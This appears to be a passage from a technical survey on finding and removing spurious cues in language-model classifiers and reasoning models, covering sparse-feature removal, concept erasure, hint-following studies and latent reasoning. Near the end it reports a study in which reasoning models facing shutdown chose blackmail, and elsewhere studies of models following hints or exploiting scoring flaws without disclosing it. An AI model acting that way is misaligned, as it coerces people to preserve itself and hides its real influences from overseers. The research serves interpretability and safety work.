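The reward model shows why the last step works. Suppose the longer answer won in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and a model that uses only length scores the longer answer higher by $s$. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which gives $s=\ln(7/3)\approx0.85$. The loss is then 0.36 on the 700 pairs and 1.20 on the other 300. If training instead minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, any lead for the longer answer raises the loss on the 300 pairs, so the best choice is $s=0$, with a loss of 0.69 on both groups. Only information that helps in both groups can lower the larger loss further.

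In one study, 26 non-experts spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets. One dataset contained the land birds and waterbirds described earlier. The other contained photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the known cue was gender. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it does worst.

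| Training | Birds | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Equal weight for each class | 48.6% | 65.8% |
| People's phrases, average | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Labels for the cue on every picture (Group DRO) | 81.3% | 89.2% |

On the face data, the phrases gave much of the benefit of full labels for far less work. But the averages include only each person's best phrase, and choosing that phrase by worst-group accuracy requires labels for the cue. On the bird data, average accuracy also fell from 96.0 to 84.1 percent.

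Lee and colleagues then used the system themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found 31 cues that they believe nobody had reported. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the harder groups from 21.1 to 28.7 percent and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

The third step is the weak point for text. A word count can split answers by length almost perfectly, but a split by sarcasm or dialect would be only as accurate as the model used to detect it. Like the error-based searches described earlier, the method also fails when the cue always matches the label, for example if the longer answer won in every pair.

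### Removing sparse features

SHIFT, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, is meant for that situation. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few readable parts:

$$h=\sum_i f_i(h)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon .$$

Each $v_i$ is the direction of a sparse feature and $f_i(h)$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. The constant $b$ is the same for all inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Given a classifier built on a language model, the method has four steps:

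1. Find the sparse features behind the classifier's accuracy. For each one, estimate how much the loss on the correct label would change if its strength were zero. Testing every feature separately would take too many runs, so the researchers use gradients at ten points between the real value and zero, much as in Integrated Gradients. They add up the effects over all token positions, average over examples, and keep the features with large effects.
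2. Let a person judge each feature. The person sees the passages of general text where it is most active and the tokens whose probabilities change most without it, and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero, which subtracts $f_i(h)\,v_i$ from the hidden states.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data with those features still removed.

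The method suits spread-out cues because its first step sums each feature's contributions over positions. A feature that contributes 0.01 at each of 60 positions gets a total of 0.6, and the person judges it once, without having to say where in the text it is.

Reading the examples that activate a feature most strongly is an informal way to decide what it means, but editing an example can test that interpretation. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a feature of GPT-2 small that seemed to respond to words ending in "-self". In "He said that himself was hungry", the feature's activation at "himself" was 1.35. It dropped to 0 when they replaced the word with "him".

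### Gender and profession in biographies

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The task was to tell professors from nurses using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly, and nothing in the labels favoured profession over gender as a cue. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

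The first step found 67 features. The researchers removed 55 that they judged irrelevant, such as those that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. In the table, "match with gender" is the share of predictions that would be right if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman". A classifier that ignores gender would score 50 percent on this measure.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
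|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed after human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are equal in size, we can also use the first two columns to calculate accuracy on biographies that fit the training pattern and on those that break it. The original classifier was right on about 99 percent of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25 percent of female professors and male nurses. Removing the features lowered the first figure to 92.5 percent and raised the second to 84.5 percent. The drop on typical biographies is to be expected, since gender had predicted profession perfectly for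 them.

Removing features chosen by a person gave better results in the worst group than removing features chosen automatically with gender labels. One possible reason is that the automatic method removes the features that most affect the prediction of gender, even if the prediction of profession depends on them too, while a person can keep those features. Removing neurons worked less well, even when the labels were used to choose them, and the researchers found almost no neurons interpretable enough to judge by hand.

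Marks and colleagues present the method as one that works even if nobody knows the cue in advance. The test supports this only partly, because the people who judged the features had designed the experiment and knew that the cue was gender. In the image study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who had not been warned were much less willing to reject a flawed classifier. Someone who had never thought about gender might likewise have judged some of the 55 features harmless.

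### Larger models and a faster search

Yin and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso. For this task, CircuitLasso averages each sparse feature in one layer over all the tokens of a biography, then fits a linear classifier to these averages with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A person inspects the features with the largest weights and zeroes out those linked to gender. CircuitLasso therefore replaces the original classifier with one that reads sparse features directly, whereas SHIFT repairs the original.

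| Method | 2B: profession | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT, removal only | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, removal only | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Sparse linear probe | 90.5% | 87.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
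| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

A larger model does not solve the problem by itself. When gender gives the answer in the training data, even the original 9-billion-parameter classifier is only 23 percent accurate on one group.

Retraining matters much more on these models than it did on Pythia-70M. After removal alone, SHIFT's predictions on the smaller Gemma model matched gender only 51.6 percent of the time, so the classifier seems to have relied little on gender, but its worst-group accuracy was still 43.7 percent. The removal had probably damaged the classifier in some other way, for instance by making it favour one profession. Retraining on the same biased data repaired this damage without restoring the reliance on gender, because the gender features were no longer available.

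CircuitLasso's main advantage is speed. Its search and removal took 47 seconds on the smaller Gemma model, compared with 371 for SHIFT, and 107 seconds compared with 908 on the larger one. These times exclude the time a person spends reading the selected features. At a minute per feature, reading the 55 that CircuitLasso selected on the smaller model would take almost an hour, so saving five minutes of computation would make little difference.

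The simpler methods also come close. The concept bottleneck gives a classifier only the similarities between a text's representation and a list of named concepts. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it matches the best worst-group result in the table. Apart from the original classifier and the two removal-only results, the figures for that model are so close that the task hardly distinguishes the methods.

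### Erasing a labelled concept

Concept erasure removes a property from the hidden states without anyone having to interpret features, but it needs labels for that property. LEACE (2023) changes the hidden states as little as possible, measured by average squared distance, so that no linear classifier can predict the property better than by giving every input the same answer. Elazar and colleagues worked toward this by training one probe after another, while LEACE calculates the change in a single step from averages over labelled examples.

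A hidden state with two numbers shows what the labels have to contain. Let $g$ be $+1$ for a man and $-1$ for a woman, let $p$ be $+1$ for a professor and $-1$ for a nurse, and let the hidden state be $(g,p)$. If both values are equally common and the correlation between $g$ and $p$ is $\rho$, LEACE turns the hidden state into

$$(0,\;p-\rho g).$$

It removes gender and also the part of profession that gender predicts. With balanced data, $\rho=0$ and profession is unchanged. With $\rho=0.9$, a male professor's second number shrinks from 1 to 0.1 and a female professor's grows to 1.9, but the sign still gives the profession. With $\rho=1$, as in the training biographies, the result is $(0,0)$ for everyone, so a classifier has nothing to learn from.

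This is why Marks and colleagues count LEACE among the methods that need disambiguating data, which are labelled examples where the cue and the target do not match. SHIFT replaces those labels with a person's judgement of a few dozen features.

Length is much better suited to erasure, because counting words is enough to label it and most collections of preferences include pairs in which the shorter answer won. But as in the example with $\rho=0.9$, if thorough answers tend to be long, erasing length will also shrink the signal for thoroughness in typical answers. The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, so later layers of a network might recover the erased property nonlinearly.

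### Features that are missing, mixed or misread

SHIFT can remove only features that the autoencoder has learned. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, the error $\varepsilon$ accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the hidden states. Removing features does not change this error, so a cue encoded in it can remain.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) tested the effect of missing features by keeping only 4,096 of the 32,768 features in each autoencoder for Pythia-70M. Worst-group accuracy on the biographies then reached only 48.6 percent, or 57.1 percent after retraining, and the predictions still matched gender more than two thirds of the time. Training the reduced autoencoders further on text similar to five of the biographies raised worst-group accuracy to 78.8 percent, or 88.5 percent after retraining.

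With the same extra training, the full autoencoders gave 88.5 percent without retraining the classifier, compared with 76.0 percent for SHIFT with general autoencoders. Part of that gain may come from how Muhamed and colleagues selected the features to remove. They used gender labels to choose the features and tuned their number on separate data, while 76.0 percent is exactly what Marks and colleagues had reported using human judgement to choose features.

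A sparse autoencoder trained on general text is especially likely to lack a feature for a rare cue such as a site tag, since it might hardly ever have seen the tag. It could also lack a feature for length, because sparse features are active on few inputs, while every text has a length and a model may represent it as a quantity that is always present.

Even when an autoencoder finds the cue, it may divide it among many features. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) removed the 20 features most associated with gender from one layer of Pythia-70M. They then measured how much this closed the gap between the biased classifier and one trained on balanced data. Their best combination of eight autoencoders closed 6.6 percent of the gap for professors and nurses, and 1.3 to 4.5 percent for three other pairs of professions. By the same measure, Marks and colleagues closed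 86 percent by removing 55 features from several layers. Because the studies differ in both the number of features and the number of layers, the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. It does show that removing a small number of features strongly associated with gender can leave most of the gap.

Gadgil and colleagues also point out that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find partly different features. A person who has judged every feature of one autoencoder has therefore not seen everything the model represents.

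Some features carry information about both the cue and the task. A feature that responds to "midwife", for example, reflects both gender and nursing. Removing it lowers accuracy, but keeping it lets the model still use the cue. Yin and colleagues saw features in later layers of GPT-2 small merge concepts from several earlier ones, so the choice of layer may affect how often features mix cue and task. In a reward model, a feature for numbered steps could indicate a careful answer or just a long one, and a yes-or-no judgement can't distinguish the two.

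People can misjudge what a feature represents. They see the passages of general text where it is most active, which may make it look like a feature for legal language, though in biographies it might mostly separate men from women. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated how closely each feature was related to gender and to profession. Its agreement with human ratings, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If half of the features were related to gender, a kappa of 0.44 would mean agreement on 72 percent of all the features.

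The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions after looking at where the ratings differed on 60 hand-labelled examples, so agreement on new features could be lower. The judge also tended to miss real connections. When it misses a connection to gender, SHIFT leaves the cue in place, and when it misses one to profession, SHIFT removes something the classifier needs.

These SHIFT experiments all used classifiers on models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers already knew the cue in the biographies. To test whether the method works on a cue nobody has named, researchers would have to give the features to people who don't know what is wrong with the classifier, then use rewritten texts to measure how much the classifier relies on the cue.

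## Models that write out their reasoning

Most of the models discussed so far go straight from the input to a verdict or score. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in thousands of tokens. A cue in the prompt can therefore affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer.

The written steps do influence the answer. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave four open models reasoning for a different question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Between 53 and 75 percent of the answers changed, and the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 62.8 to 43.4 percent. But this doesn't show that a model's own steps usually determine its answer, because reasoning about another question is a very disruptive edit.

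### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a user adds the hint "A professor thinks the answer is B" to a question whose correct answer is C. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the reasoning the model writes without the hint, and $c_h$ the reasoning it writes with it. If $p(x,c)$ is the probability of answering B given a prompt and some reasoning, then

$$\text{total effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h,c_h)-p(x,c)\big],$$
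$$\text{direct effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\big],$$
$$\text{indirect effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)\big].$$

The direct effect adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning. The indirect effect leaves the hint out but uses the reasoning that it produced. With invented numbers:

| Prompt | Reasoning | Rate of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| Hint | Written with the hint | 60% |
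| Hint | Written without the hint | 15% |
| No hint | Written with the hint | 55%, if the effects add |

The total effect is 50 points, of which 5 are direct and 45 depend on the changed reasoning. The last row is worth measuring because the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total. If it were 40 percent, the indirect effect would be 30 points, and the remaining 15 would appear only when the hint and the changed reasoning occurred together. This could happen if the new reasoning were ambiguous and the hint affected how the model interpreted it.

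Regenerating the reasoning shows what would have happened if the user had left the hint out, which is reliance as defined at the start. Holding the reasoning fixed shows whether the hint still matters once the model has written its steps. Someone who ran only the second test would find an effect of 5 points and might conclude that the hint hardly mattered, a mistake much like the self-attribution fallacy that Nguyen describes. The direct effect can also be small because the old reasoning ends with "so the answer is C" and the model simply copies it, so it is better to cut the reasoning off before its conclusion.

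In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) measured both effects in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed from zero for every model on all three datasets and was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger when a metadata tag gave the answer outright, and the indirect effect was larger when black squares marked the answer. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the tag's indirect effect was negative, meaning that the reasoning written with the tag made the tagged answer less likely.

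A cue can also make the written steps matter less to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares reasoning with and without a cue on 100 examples and reports that the cue sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer. The number hardly changed in the five examples where the model resisted the cue, though five is too few to support a firm conclusion. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) tests whether the answer depends on the written reasoning by replacing the model's hidden states at the reasoning tokens and comparing the damage with that from matched control replacements. In some cases the difference was close to zero even though the reasoning looked plausible.

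### Following a hint and mentioning it

Most research on cues in reasoning models uses hints like the professor's. It measures two things that are easy to confuse: reliance (whether the hint changed the answer) and disclosure (whether the model's text mentions the hint).

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests, suggested answers and patterns in example questions shifted models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned these cues. The models predated the current kind of reasoning training. In 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the test on two reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. According to Young, they also found that when reinforcement learning made a model use hints more, the model mentioned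 them less than 2 percent of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask each question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer. The hint might be a professor's opinion, a claim that the model chose this answer before, a metadata tag, or a statement that the answer comes from the grading system or from a stolen answer key. (A sixth type only reorders the options.)
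3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. For those cases only, have Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning acknowledges depending on the hint.

The five worded hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total, and the judge found an acknowledgment of the hint in 69.7 percent of these. The table shows both measurements for some of the models.

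| Model | Hint changed the answer | Reasoning acknowledged it, when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% |

Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged hints least often of all 12 models, but it followed them only half as often as Qwen3.5-27B did. Multiplying the two columns shows that both models followed a hint without acknowledging it in roughly 14 percent of hinted runs. Ranking models by acknowledgment alone would make Seed-1.6-Flash look much worse than Qwen3.5-27B.

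The acknowledgment rates depend heavily on the judging method. For the professor's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgment in 53.9 percent of cases, while keyword matching backed by a panel of three other models found one in 97.3 percent. A model can write "the professor says B, but let me check" and then argue for B, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as an acknowledgment. The wording of the hint also matters. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice that of Chen and colleagues, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. Young ran each prompt once and did not compare the hints with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so some of the switches counted in the influence rates may have had nothing to do with the hint's content.

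By a rough keyword count, 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment in the final answer. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is a short summary and leaves most things out. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

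Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention a hint does not prove the reasoning unfaithful. A written explanation compresses a large computation and has to omit something, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete but still describe steps that affected the answer. They took cases where the hint had changed the answer without being mentioned and replaced the whole reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20 percent of the time, so the written reasoning had influenced some of the answers.

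They also sampled many responses to each question and found that, with the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts approached 90 percent for gemma-3-4b. This is weaker support for their argument. If each response independently had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89 percent of the time, but someone reading a single response would usually see no mention. The model that judged mentions was also unreliable. By the researchers' own reading, only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31 percent of the real ones.

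### Finding the steps that matter

If a cue works mainly through the written reasoning, one way to find which steps it works through is to stop the model after each sentence, force it to answer, and see when the answer changes. This test can identify a step that comes too late, because a calculation that changes the forced answer may have been inevitable once the model chose its plan.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model continue instead. To score sentence $S_i$, they do the following:

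1. Keep the reasoning up to and including $S_i$, have the model finish it 100 times, and record the final answers $A$.
2. Keep only the reasoning before $S_i$ and have the model finish it 100 times. It writes some other sentence $T_i$ in that place and carries on to an answer $A'$.
3. Discard the runs in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$.
4. Compare the two sets of answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

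The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

They applied this to 20 solutions of difficult mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Forced answers suggested that calculations mattered most, while resampling pointed to plans and expressions of doubt. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, declined until sentence 13. That sentence, a plan to convert the number to decimal, sharply raised the chance, although an answer forced at that point would still have been wrong.

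The method takes a lot of compute. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so scoring every sentence in a typical one takes about 14,400 continuations. Redundancy is also a problem, as it was for the deletion scores of the two mentions of a website. If the model would have produced the same idea two sentences later anyway, removing it once changes little.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by resampling until the idea stays out of the rest of the reasoning. They also used resampling to study hints that the reasoning never mentions. They chose 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's opinion made the same 14-billion-parameter model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a certain wrong answer. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, added its first sentence to a prompt with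 no hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, and no single sentence caused the increase. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small decisions about which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30 percent less often with the hint.

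The climb alone is not strong evidence about the hint, because the researchers selected reasoning that ended at that answer. Reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably also have moved the model towards it, and comparing the two would show how much the hint added. The drop in "Wait" is less affected by this problem, since it comes from comparing reasoning with and without the hint.

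Resampling finds influential steps but doesn't connect them to particular words in the prompt. CAGE, Walker and Ewetz's method described earlier, tries to make that connection by multiplying attribution scores along every path from the prompt through the generated text.

They tested the method on school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. For each problem, they calculated what share of the necessary sentences received roughly equal credit for the final answer. When the underlying scores came from deleting sentences, tracing the paths raised this share from 19–26 percent to 42–44 percent across four models. When the scores came from Integrated Gradients, tracing made little difference for most models. Tracing also did better in every test that deleted high-scoring sentences and measured how much less probable the original output became.

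Those tests rescore text the model has already written. They don't let it reason again, so they can't show what it would have written without the hint. If a hint works partly by stopping the model from writing "Wait", the missing sentence has no tokens, so no path can run through it. For a known hint, regenerating the reasoning with and without it and comparing the results is simpler and measures the hint's effect more directly. CAGE is more useful for suggesting which part of a long prompt to test.

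### Training for the same answer with and without the cue

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it would have without one. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) applied it to written reasoning. The original model first writes a response to the plain question, and training then raises the probability of that same response after the prompt with the cue:

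$$L=-\log p_\theta(c,y\mid x_h),\qquad (c,y)\ \text{written by the original model for}\ x .$$

This resembles CAIPI's copies, which vary the cue and keep the label, except that the target is the model's own response, right or wrong. Because the target includes the reasoning $c$ as well as the answer $y$, the loss acts on both routes. In the professor example, most of the 50 points come from the reasoning, and the loss would push the model to write the same reasoning it writes without the hint.

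Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, later compared matching the model's outputs with matching its internal activations. The two methods reduced agreement with users' mistaken beliefs equally well. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a student that sees a user's wrong suggestion to match a teacher that sees only the question.

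These methods reduce reliance on a cue, but it is less clear that they teach a model when to rely on one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods, each of which matches one of the following: the output, the activations, the attention patterns, or how often the model gives the suggested answer. The training data were 1,213 questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions of this kind less often. On Gemma, two removed at least three quarters of the effect and the other two removed about half.

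Training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong by itself and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less often, and the two drops differed by at most 7 points. This is unsurprising given the training loss. On 144 of the 239 training questions where the suggestion was correct, Gemma's own answer disagreed with it, so training taught the model to reject the correct suggestion and keep its own wrong answer.

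The correction also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In Llama trained to match activations, it removed 82 percent of the effect of suggestions placed before the answer options, but only 17 percent of the effect of equally strong ones placed after them. The main exception was Llama trained to match answer rates, where the difference was much smaller. The researchers also reset the attention heads that carry suggestions to the answer, giving them their values from the prompt without the suggestion. This fixed 60 to 91 percent of the errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads fixed at most 12 percent. So training had left the old mechanism in place but weakened its effect.

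The models in this study answered with a single letter, so the results apply only to answers given without written reasoning. Training on full reasoning might have a different effect, since the model could then evaluate a suggestion before answering. However, one result suggests that this doesn't help enough. According to Gupta and colleagues, Tang and Khanna (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with an equivalent target, and these also became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer.

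Whether a model should use a suggested answer depends on the task. In an exam meant to test the model's own knowledge, a professor's opinion is an irrelevant cue even when it is right. But when the model is assisting a user who may know something it doesn't, that opinion is relevant, and a model that has learned to ignore it is less useful. A test that includes only wrong suggestions can't detect this loss of usefulness.

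### Training models to mention the cue

The alternative is to train the model to write out what influenced its answer, without trying to change the answer itself. Zaman and Srivastava mention one such method, Verbalization Fine-Tuning (Turpin and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to write out when they are exploiting a flaw in how their work is scored. They think it is unclear how well the method generalizes, because the tests closely resembled the training data.

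This training aims to make the model disclose a hint's influence. Suppose the professor's hint changes the answer in 50 of 100 cases, and the model mentions the hint in 20 of those. Successful disclosure training might raise the number of mentions to 45. A reader could then discount those 45 answers, but the hint would still change 50. Consistency training might cut the number of changed answers to 5, with the hint mentioned in only one. The acknowledgment rate would then fall from 40 to 20 percent, even though the number of answers changed without a mention would fall from 30 to 4. It therefore makes sense to report the number of answers changed and the number changed without a mention, as well as the ratio.

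The two kinds of training can also work against each other. Training a model to reproduce the reasoning it writes without a hint teaches it to write reasoning that doesn't mention the hint. When the model still follows a hint, it may therefore be less likely to say so than it was before the training.

### Marking a step as irrelevant

Region feedback seems to extend naturally to written reasoning. A person marks a sentence such as "The professor is an expert, so B is probably right" as irrelevant, and training discourages the model from writing it. If the sentence helped cause the answer, preventing it should change the answer. But if the sentence only described an influence that reached the answer another way, the model may learn to stop writing such sentences while still following professors. That would be worse than doing nothing, because the evidence of the influence would be gone.

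The wording of a step doesn't show whether it drives the model's answer or only reports on it. Macar and colleagues studied four reasoning models in an invented scenario where a model about to be shut down can blackmail someone. The reasoning sometimes included lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like the motive. These lines were easy to remove by resampling, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect, so someone who marked only the line about survival would probably have corrected a report. The threat of shutdown could still have shaped the plan without the model stating it as a reason.

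Replacing a step by hand is not a much better test. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the models often ignored them, and the effect on the decision was usually close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced on resampling had much larger effects. So a step may still matter even if correcting it by hand doesn't change the decision.

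A marked step is therefore better treated as a reason to suspect something in the prompt. If the marked sentence mentions the professor, one can remove the professor from the prompt, regenerate the reasoning many times and see whether the answers change. If they do, consistency training on the hint addresses the cause, even when the hint's influence is spread over dozens of sentences that nobody would mark. After training on marked steps, the same comparison would show whether the hint's total effect had fallen or the model had only stopped mentioning it.

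## Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some models use latent reasoning, in which they feed a hidden state back in as the next input several times before writing an answer. A cue in the prompt can affect these intermediate steps just as it affects written ones, but there is no text to read or mark.

### Replacing written steps with vectors

COCONUT, a method from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, uses the last hidden state itself as the next input, instead of the embedding of a chosen token. If $x_n$ is a special marker that starts the latent reasoning, the inputs are

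$$e(x_1),\dots,e(x_n),\;h_n,\;h_{n+1},\;h_{n+2},\dots$$

where $e(x_i)$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $h_n$ is the last hidden state at position $n$. A second marker switches the model back to writing.

The training introduces the vectors in stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on questions with written reasoning and answers.
2. Replace the first written step with one or two vectors, and train the model to write the remaining steps and the answer.
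3. Replace the second step as well, and continue until the model writes only the answer.

The training loss covers only the remaining text, so the hidden vectors don't have to represent the reasoning steps they replace. They can encode anything that helps predict the later text, including an input cue.

Hao and colleagues tested COCONUT on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 34.1 percent, compared with 42.9 percent for written reasoning and 16.5 percent for answering directly. On ProsQA, where the model must follow chains of statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus", it scored 97.0 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for written reasoning. When they ran the staged training with fixed placeholder tokens instead of vectors, the model scored 96.6 percent on ProsQA but only 24.1 percent on GSM8K, so feeding hidden states back made a clear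 difference only on the arithmetic.

CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, trains one model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, it learns to write the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at one position, the colon in "The answer is:":

$$L_{\text{match}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}-h^{l}_{\text{student}}\big| .$$

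The sum runs over the model's $M$ layers, and this loss changes only the student's side. With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7 percent on GSM8K, almost the same as written reasoning (44.1 percent). With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 55.6 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for written reasoning.

Shen and colleagues left the final step out of the teacher's reasoning to prevent a shortcut. If that step was included, the teacher could copy the result from it, and the teacher's hidden state at the colon would contain less of the reasoning. Including the step lowered CODI's score from 43.7 to 31.7 percent. A teacher that relied on a cue in the question could pass that reliance on to the student in the same way.

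### What an auditor can still read

With latent reasoning, an auditor can't check whether the steps mention a professor's hint, and can't mark a sentence as irrelevant. The auditor also can't resample a step without changing the method, because the same prompt always produces the same vectors.

COCONUT offers a partial substitute, since an auditor can end the latent reasoning early and make the model write out the rest. Hao and colleagues did this on a ProsQA problem. After one vector, the model gave the most likely next category a probability of 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. They concluded that the vectors hold several possible paths at once and that the model gradually narrows them down.

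Shen and colleagues treated each CODI vector as an ordinary hidden state and looked up the five tokens it made most probable. These often included the intermediate results of the calculation. The decoded results matched the reference solution 97.1 percent of the time on problems with one intermediate result, 83.9 percent with two and 75.0 percent with three. But these figures cover only problems that the model answered correctly, and an auditor would most need to read the vectors when the answer is wrong.

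The numbers that can be read from hidden vectors may also have little to do with how the model reaches its answer. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) looked for the same patterns in GPT-2 models trained with placeholder tokens. These models showed the same narrowing of paths on ProsQA. On GSM8K, their hidden states matched the reference results more often than CODI's did, although they solved only 26.4 percent of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8 percent. Neither pattern is therefore specific to reasoning with vectors, and neither shows that the model uses what an auditor can read.

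### Swapping and steering the vectors

To test whether latent vectors affect the answer, Zhang and colleagues swapped them between 1,000 MMLU questions. They compared this with swapping written reasoning, as described in the previous section. Each model used five latent vectors or at most five written steps.

| Model | Accuracy with written steps, before and after swap | Accuracy with vectors, before and after swap | Answers changed by swapping vectors |
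|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

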